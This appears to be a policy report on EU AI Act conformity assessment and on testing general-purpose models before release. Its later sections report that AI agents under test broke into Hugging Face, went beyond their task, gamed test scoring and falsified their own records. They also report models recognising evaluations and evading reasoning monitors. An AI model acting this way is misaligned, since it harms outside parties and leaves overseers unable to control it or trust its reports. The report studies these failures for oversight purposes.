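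| Article | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Independence from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system; no consultancy; expert staff; liability insurance | The provider still chooses the notified body, pays it and can leave it |
| 32 | Authorities presume that an assessor meets Article 31 if it follows the harmonised standards for assessors | Following good procedures does not remove the wish to keep a client |
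| 33 | Subcontractors and subsidiaries must meet Article 31, and the notified body answers for their work | The provider must agree to them, so it can block a particular outside tester |
| 34 | The notified body must be rigorous and show its files to the national authority on request | It must also avoid "unnecessary burdens", which a client can cite against extra tests |
| 35 | The Commission publishes a list of notified bodies | The list need not show how often each one refuses a certificate |
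| 36 | The national authority investigates suspected failures and can suspend or withdraw a designation | Somebody first has to give it reason for suspicion |
| 37 | The Commission can investigate too, and can withdraw the designation if the member state fails to act | The same, and the Commission must ask the member state first |
| 38 | Notified bodies coordinate their practice in a group | They may all settle on the same lenient practice |

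The ban on consultancy in the European Commission's *Article 31* prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an assessor helps a company write its technical file and then approves it. The article doesn't expressly address whether a sister company in the same group may sell that advice. It also omits the rule in the EU's 2008 template for product laws that forbids assessors to tie the pay of their managers and staff to the number or results of assessments. The general duty of impartiality might cover such pay, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce.

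Under the European Commission's *Article 34*, the national authority that designated a notified body can ask for all its documents, including those of its clients. An authority that used this power regularly could notice if a notified body never asked for further tests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*, the authority must act if it concludes that a notified body is failing in its duties, and must ensure that wrongly issued certificates are suspended or withdrawn. Other certificates can stay valid for nine months after a designation ends, if there is no risk and another notified body takes over. There are very few notified bodies for AI, so there may be none to take over, and an authority might hesitate to close a bad one because its honest clients would suffer too. The European Commission's *Article 37* lets the Commission act when a national authority protects an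 assessor from its own country.

A company can still shop around for a lenient assessor. *Article 45* requires notified bodies to tell each other about refusals, but it doesn't mention applications that a company withdraws because it expects a refusal. The Medical Devices Regulation requires notified bodies to report those withdrawals too. The ban on applying to more than one notified body at once covers only the same application, so a company could make a few changes to its software and argue that the new application is different.

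### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had approval to fill its breast implants with silicone gel from one supplier, Nusil, but it filled many of them with its own gel, made from industrial silicone. After the French authorities discovered this in 2010, the health ministry advised all the women concerned to have the implants removed as a precaution, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

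PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). In those ten years, TÜV never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

PIP hid its own gel during the annual visits. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) concluded that the purchase records would have exposed the company, because it had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. In the court's view, this mismatch called for further investigation, especially unannounced visits, which would have uncovered the deception.

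Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. The court ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. This rule is weak because an auditor who never opens the purchase records is unlikely to come across such evidence.

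The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when patients can claim damages from them. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) says this returned the question of direct liability to the national courts, which had already disagreed. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported before the ruling that a French court had found TÜV liable, but none of the German courts that had decided PIP cases had. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that patients can in principle sue a notified body.

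French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, and TÜV had to pay 1,700 women a total of €5.8 million in advance. In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV, and the women were supposed to pay the money back, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. France's highest civil court quashed that judgment in 2018. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges should have considered whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the mismatch in the gel.

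In 2021 the appeal courts in Aix and Paris both held TÜV liable, although the Paris court did so only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010. TÜV challenged the Aix judgment before the Cour de cassation, the highest court, which heard the case in March 2023. Thirteen years after the fraud was discovered, the court confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

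### What changed after PIP

In 2013 the European Commission told notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits, and the Medical Devices Regulation later made this a legal duty. Notified bodies must now audit each manufacturer of all but the simplest devices at least once a year, and must also carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products. That check would probably have caught PIP. Experts from other member states and the Commission help examine a notified body before it is designated, but manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body that audits them.

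The AI Act adopted few of these reforms. Annex VII, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, doesn't specify when periodic audits take place and doesn't mention unannounced visits, which even the law in force during the PIP fraud expressly permitted. Other member states can object to the designation of an AI assessor, but the Act doesn't require them to help examine the assessor.

A notified body that reads the stadium company's file and visits by appointment would be in roughly the same position as TÜV. The company could show it one version of the software and sell another. Such a swap is easier to detect with software than with implants, because the notified body can compute a digital fingerprint of the version it tested and compare it with the version a stadium runs. It could also look for hidden test runs in the company's bills for computing time, much as an auditor could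 have counted the barrels of gel. Annex VII entitles it to "all necessary information", so it could ask for these records, but it doesn't have to.

The PIP case is weaker evidence about the effect of payment. The French courts found that TÜV had not been vigilant enough, which doesn't show that it was lenient in order to keep PIP as a client. An assessor on a public salary might also have trusted the paperwork. Measuring the effect of payment would require changing how some assessors are paid and not others.

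### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran this experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with its environmental regulator. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. The experiment studied a somewhat less polluting group of these factories, which choose and pay the private firms that audit them.

The rules for auditors were strict. Each team of four needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. A firm could lose its licence for a false report. Yet before the experiment, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000.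 Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the required measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
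- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeated ones earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely, which brings the rate down to about 6%, and they reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher. Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those under the old system, a modest reduction given how much factories differ. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

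Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, and they reported more truthfully where the factory neither chose nor paid them. This is a problem for Article 31, which mostly regulates what kind of organisation an assessor is. Gujarat's auditors were qualified and knew how to measure pollution, but they had no financial incentive to measure it properly when the factory chose and paid them.

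Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not separate their effects, though other data suggest that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeated measurements, a factory could bribe an assigned auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the checks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory costs would still cut corners. The central fund held research money, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the audited companies have to pay into it.

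Whether the result applies to AI depends on what the assessor checks. Like a pollution reading, a hiring tool's shortlisting ratio for women can be measured again by a second tester, and the weather doesn't affect it. Two honest assessors may disagree about whether recruiters can oversee the tool properly, because that is a matter of judgement. A repeated check is also useless if the second assessor reads the same documents and test report from the developer. In Gujarat, the engineers took their own samples at the factory outlet. The equivalent for AI is to run the software on data the developer has never seen.

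Gujarat also had legal limits for each pollutant, while the AI Act has no limit for a shortlisting ratio. Its factories had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator often punished the worst polluters, sometimes by cutting off their electricity. European assessors may already be more honest than auditors who sold reports for $200, which would leave less for such a reform to improve. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors or countries.

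### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software like the CV company's tool, since July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, including the ratios between groups, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law excludes auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the seller. But the employer or seller still picks and pays the auditor, and the law sets no ratio at which a tool fails.

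In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that carry more weight than any other factor or can override a human decision, so the other employers were not necessarily breaking it. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool, and one with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that it is exempt.

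The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about a hiring tool, three quarters of the calls were misrouted.

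Too few audits appeared for these findings to show much about whether paid auditors flatter their clients. They are more useful as a warning about letting companies decide whether a duty applies to them. The AI Act has a similar weakness, since providers first judge for themselves whether their system is high-risk. Its penalties are much higher than New York's maximum of $1,500 per violation, and its registration duty creates a record of each exemption, but authorities still have to check those exemptions.

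### Why more documents may not mean more verification

Requiring longer technical files under the AI Act may not do much to improve weak assessments. In Burnat and Davidson's July 2026 model of proxy compliance, a seller makes its product only as easy to audit as buyers or the law require, because anything more would cost money and help others find its faults. The evidence a regulator sees therefore depends largely on the seller, unless someone else can collect it independently.

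In their invented example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the seller does nothing. The table extends the example to a customer who can't switch to a competitor at all.

| Rule | Reduction in the probability of harm | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| Basic auditability requirement, no independent audits | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Requirement doubled, no independent audits | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Basic requirement plus strong independent audits | 0.60 | 0 |
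| The same audits, but the auditors produce a quarter of the evidence | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The second row makes paperwork look more useful than it is, because doubling the requirement in the model also makes the product easier to audit. Fifty more pages about a bias test don't make auditing easier if nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The last row represents auditors who depend on their client or see only what it shows them. Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become proxy compliance, since the auditor and the client both benefit from looking rigorous. They add that companies can negotiate which data and measures an audit covers and who may publish the results.

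A notified body under Annex VII could fall in either of the last two rows, depending on whether it relies on the stadium company's test report or runs the software on photographs it collected itself.

### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

Having a public authority assign assessors removes the reward for leniency most directly, because assessors can't attract clients by being easy on them. But the authority needs several competent assessors to choose from, and for AI there may not be enough for years. In areas with only one or two notified bodies, assignment would change very little. A random draw could also give the stadium company an assessor who knows mostly about medical scans, so the authority would have to draw only from assessors with the right expertise.

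With pooled fees, providers pay into a fund that pays the assessor. The price can then cover proper tests, and a provider can't withhold payment after a bad result. But if providers still chose the assessor, they would decide which one got the money. The fund would also need different rates for different systems, since assessing a camera that counts visitors' moods costs less than assessing one that identifies faces in a crowd of 40,000.

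Unannounced checks are probably the easiest remedy to introduce, since authorities can already examine products on the market and ask notified bodies for their files. An authority could pick one in five certificates at random and repeat the main tests on its own data. If a notified body had approved ten bad systems, the chance that at least one would be rechecked is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 40% if the authority picked one in twenty. The checks would require skilled staff and some penalty for the notified body when its results differ badly from the authority's.

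Published reports would let employers, journalists and rival assessors compare results. But, as New York shows, a company with bad results may prefer to avoid the audit altogether. It would also help to publish figures on each notified body, such as how many certificates it refuses and how often it runs its own tests. A notified body that had never refused a certificate would then be under pressure to explain why, while its clients' trade secrets would stay protected.

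Liability gives the assessor a reason to be careful, but the PIP case shows how slowly it works, and it would probably be weaker for AI. The women with PIP implants knew which product they had, while a football supporter whom the software misidentifies may never learn why the police stopped him, let alone which notified body approved the software. Article 31 requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but gives victims no right to compensation, so national law will again decide whether they have one. The Act's fines don't depend on victims bringing claims. A notified body that breaches its duties of independence or rigour can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, as a provider can.

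Random assignment combined with pooled fees and rechecks comes closest to what worked in Gujarat .

The Commission will soon choose the notified body for biometric systems that fall to the AI Office, but under the European Union's amending regulation the provider will still pay that body directly. Direct payment matters less when the provider can't choose the body, as long as it also can't bargain over the price or delay payment. The regulation doesn't say how the Commission will pick the notified body or who will set the fee. It also doesn't stop the notified body from seeking other work from the same company, such as certifying its medical devices.

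## Whether testing general-purpose models before release prevents harm

Unlike the stadium company, the developer of a general-purpose model needs no conformity assessment or CE mark, even if the model is one of the most capable in the world. The developer tests the model, decides itself whether the risks are acceptable, and normally sends the AI Office a report by the time of release. These duties have applied since August 2025, so there is some experience with them, but none yet with the rules for hiring tools.

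### What applies instead of a conformity assessment

The AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. Article 51 presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. One chip performing a million billion calculations a second would need over 300 years to do that many. The Commission can also designate a similarly capable model as posing systemic risk, even if it was trained with less computing power.

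Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them
- to keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure

The article doesn't explain how to do any of this. Most large developers rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts wrote its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is optional, and providers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so it protects a provider less than a harmonised standard would.

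The website AI for Less Suffering, which reproduces parts of the Commission's list, names Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Amazon and Anthropic have also signed. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and as of January 2026 large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. Article 55 binds all these companies if their models qualify and are on the EU market.

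### How a developer judges its own model

A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce risks, and must approve it internally at least two weeks before release. It then carries out a full risk assessment of the model, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

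Every assessment has to cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with large cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. The provider tests the model for each risk, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages, but a word such as "moderate" is enough.

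The provider decides what is acceptable by defining measurable tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do. For cyberattacks, one tier might be finding software flaws with an expert's help, and the next might be breaking into a well-defended company network without help. The provider also describes the safeguards each tier would require and adds a safety margin, because tests may not reveal everything a model can do.

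Two developers could place the same model in different tiers and both follow the Code. The CV company has the same freedom when it chooses between a limit of 0.80 and one of 0.65, but a bad choice of tier could do much more harm. Writing the tiers down before testing at least makes it harder to move the limit after seeing the results. A provider may revise its framework later, but it must record what it changed and why, and show the new version to the AI Office.

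### The report to the AI Office

The provider must set out its conclusions in a Model Report, explaining in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. The report must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, how the provider obtained and scored them, and who influenced the decision to go ahead. For each relevant evaluation, the provider adds at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks.

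In some ways, this is stricter than internal control. The CV company hands over its technical file only if an authority requests it, while the Model Report goes to the AI Office automatically. The random examples make it harder for the provider to show only flattering results, although it draws the sample itself.

But the provider doesn't have to submit the report before release, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve it. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one without delay. Commission officials have said they want to see more of the most capable systems entering the market, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*, but the Act requires no government review before launch. If a developer wrongly concludes that its model is safe, the AI Office will probably find out only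 after the model is in use.

The Code deals better with changes after release. A provider must update its report if something undermines the report's reasoning, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new set of tools for the model. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months, whereas a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system can last four years. The provider has to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

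### When outsiders have to test the model

In addition to the provider's own tests, the Code by Samwald and colleagues requires evaluations by qualified outsiders who are financially and otherwise independent of the provider. The provider must give them enough access, information and time. For most tests, at least 20 business days is appropriate under the Code. Where appropriate, the evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and be able to read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. This would be far more access than outside evaluators usually get today.

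Under one of two exceptions, a provider doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must know of no other reason to expect more risk. This exception mostly covers smaller and cheaper versions of existing models, because a developer's next flagship will normally score higher.

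The earlier model may never have had an outside evaluation. The Code accepts as a reference any model released before the Code, as long as the provider knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A model released under the exception can later serve as the reference for another, so a series of similar models could reach the market without outside testing.

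The other exception applies if the provider can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. It may still release the model, but must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. By contrast, if the stadium company needs a notified body's certificate and can't find a notified body to issue one, it can't sell.

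The provider also picks the evaluator. The Code rules out financial dependence but doesn't specify whether receiving a fee counts as dependence. No third party assigns or pays the evaluators, whereas researchers in Gujarat did both for the pollution auditors. The Code does require the provider to explain its choice and pass on the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, without controlling what the evaluators publish.

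The rules give independent evaluators a stronger position after a model is released. The provider must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators over their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Researchers who don't need the provider's money have less reason to be lenient, but this testing happens when the model is already on the market.

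In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with President Trump in September to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. These commitments cover Meta, which refused to sign the Code, but they are voluntary, whereas the European rules can be enforced with fines.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties had almost no enforcement in their first year. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the AI Office would exercise these powers.

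| Article | Power | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | The information must be necessary to check whether the provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can include the source code | Only if the information received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | Ask a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To ask for risk reduction, an evaluation must first have raised serious and substantiated concern |
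| 101 | Fine providers, including those that ignore such requests | Up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Three percent of turnover exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million, so the fine for the largest developers depends on turnover. Officials can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was getting 38 more people, and that the Commission had opened a confidential channel for tech workers to report illegal conduct. Such tips could matter a great deal, because the AI Office will rarely learn about a dangerous test from the finished model.

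Article 92 comes closest to what supporters of outside assessment want. The AI Office can choose its own experts and tests, and the provider can't choose a more lenient assessor instead. But the AI Office decides case by case whether to use this power, and no rule requires it to test a model before it goes on sale.

Before August 2026, the Commission depended largely on developers' goodwill to examine their models. When it wanted to examine Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, a spokesperson could promise only that the AI Office would get access "if needed" once its powers took effect, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

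### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The test was meant to take place in an environment cut off from the internet and show how well the agents could exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its released products have.

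Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Next Web describes as OpenAI's flagship.

The report lists several warnings that came before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving each other messages, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both in late May |
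| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test | Staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | An internal service failed, and staff found that someone had gained an administrator's control over it | OpenAI took the service offline, tightened access and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect the break-in |
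| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it to the break-in | It warned Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to passwords and some internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

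OpenAI also gave access to outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They still tried to get a passing score, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some went ahead although they had identified the attack as outside their task.

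The investigation is more independent than a company's own account, but it has clear limits. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from most of the published text. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. The investigators spent six days at the company and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

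The evaluators took no payment, although they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge worrying that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Even an unpaid evaluator can evidently feel pressure to stay on good terms with a company, because the company also controls access.

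In the same month as the Hugging Face case, Anthropic disclosed that its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during testing, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in which agents clearly went against their developers' or users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have the most serious ones investigated independently.

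These incidents show that a model that is good at hacking can do harm during its tests. The risk is greater if the developer has removed the model's safeguards to find out how good it is. Conformity assessment hardly has to deal with this problem. The CV tool, for example, can't hurt anyone while its developer tests it on old applications.

### Whether the duties reach a model in testing

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have therefore argued that the exemption puts the summer's tests outside the Act. If OpenAI never releases its research model, it will never have to complete an assessment that is due before release.

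The case is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it was already on the market during the tests, OpenAI had Article 55 duties for that model, and an exemption for work before release wouldn't clearly help. But agents from both models worked on the same attack, and it may be hard to separate what each did.

The Commission could also point out that Article 55 tells providers to assess risks from a model's development, not only from its release or use. If the duty covered only release and use, the word "development" would have little effect. Similarly, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

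The Code addresses the earlier stages more directly. Its signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including development before release. They agree to run lighter tests at points they define in advance, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power. If a risk becomes unacceptable, or soon will, they must bring it back to an acceptable level before they continue developing or using the model. The security measures cover possible "insider threats" from AI models as well as from disgruntled employees and spies, and include keeping models in isolated environments.

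OpenAI signed the Code and isolated its agents. The Commission would therefore have to show that the isolation was too weak for models this capable, or that OpenAI should have stopped the tests after the warnings in June and early July. The second argument looks stronger, because OpenAI found an administrator-level compromise on 5 July and was testing again two days later, though it had repaired the flaws it knew about.

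However, the Code's wording does not close the gap in the law. The Code applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk and takes its definitions from the Act. If the Act doesn't count an unreleased research model as a general-purpose model, the Code may not cover it either. The Code is also voluntary, so the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act.

There is a similar doubt about incident reports. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required OpenAI's report. The Code gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before going public, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, it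 easily met the five-day deadline.

The deadline also starts only when the provider knows of an incident, so a company that monitors its tests poorly gets more time. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, so the deadline could not have started for nearly a week.

### The Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Dozens of companies received questions.

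OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October. Constantin writes that the office's first requests to the most advanced developers also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter the first test of the rules.

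In November, the Commission's questions to the two companies became public. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These are good questions for an inspector to ask, because a company's written procedures might not reveal what went wrong and what changed.

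Both companies have replied, but their answers are not public. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. These would be the first formal cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose models (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

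A case might settle whether the Act covers dangerous tests inside a company. If the Commission lost on this point, legislators would probably have to change the law before the Commission could regulate models that developers use only internally. Even if the Commission won, a fine in 2027 would come long after the break-in, though it might still persuade other developers to stop a test at the first alert.

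### Models that recognise a test

The other difficulty is that a good test result may not show how an AI model will behave in use. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards, as PIP did with its auditors' announced visits. This can happen without a secret plan, because if training rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, the model may have learned to behave well in those situations.

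A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to excerpts quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Such signs make good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, though they don't prove that the model would behave worse outside them.

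Tests can lose much of their value as evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every thousand real uses, and a tester runs 3,000 tests. If the model recognises nine out of ten of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only about 300 provide information about how it behaves in real use.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Chance of revealing the fault |
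|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 95% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 78% |
| 90% | 300 | 26% |
| 99% | 30 | 3% |

The 3/*n* limit also rises, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, if only 300 of the 3,000 tests are informative. The tester usually doesn't know which tests the model recognised, and so can't correct the limit. Running more tests of the same kind helps little if the model recognises almost all of them.

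The agents in the Hugging Face case clearly knew they were in a test. They studied how to make cheating look like honest work and how to alter the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained at least one false entry of this kind, although every case they saw was minor. Reading a model's records is one of the main ways to check whether it behaved well, so an evaluator needs a copy that the model can't change.

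Samwald and colleagues anticipated much of this. They list a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk, and require up-to-date techniques to keep models from deceiving their testers or deliberately underperforming. Tests must also be realistic enough to represent the model's behaviour outside the test environment. A provider can show this by documenting how that environment differs from the real world. This helps readers of the Model Report judge how far to trust the results, although it doesn't remove the differences.

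More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can also be more dangerous. An agent with real tools and internet access behaves more as it would in use, and it can do more damage if something goes wrong. Cutting off every connection makes the test safer but probably easier to recognise. The Code calls for both realism and isolation, and developers decide how to balance them.

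If a test finds that a model has a dangerous ability, the result is fairly reliable, because a model can't, for example, write a working attack on a computer network without having the ability to do so. A test that finds no dangerous ability is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, it may have recognised the test and performed below its ability, or the testers may not have prompted it in the right way.

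### Cases where testing led to restraint

Blockport reported that Anthropic limited access to Mythos after internal tests indicated that it could find exploitable flaws in software at scale. Tests can establish this kind of result well because the model demonstrates the ability. The developer can also reduce this kind of harm before release by limiting access, which makes the model harder for attackers to misuse.

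Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. Anthropic also set its own threshold for unacceptable danger and decided who would get access, so a competitor with the same test result might have released its model to everyone. The Code's tiers are supposed to make such decisions less ad hoc, but each company still sets its own tiers. Restricting customer access also doesn't protect anyone from a model that escapes during testing.

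OpenAI uses tests like the one that went wrong in July to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. For hacking, these include filters meant to stop a model from pursuing high-risk activity. OpenAI writes that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, its testing had helped produce guardrails that could detect such an attack, but OpenAI had not applied them to the agents it was testing. The outside investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and nobody can repeat the July incident with the guardrails on to test this one.

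OpenAI could have kept monitoring the agents without blocking their attempts at the test, which would have left the measurement largely intact. Its plan after the incident is similar and includes tighter network controls, more alerts and closer monitoring of what agents write while they reason. The last measure depends on models continuing to reason in a form that monitors can understand, and GPT-6.2 Astra's system card suggests that models are already doing so less reliably.
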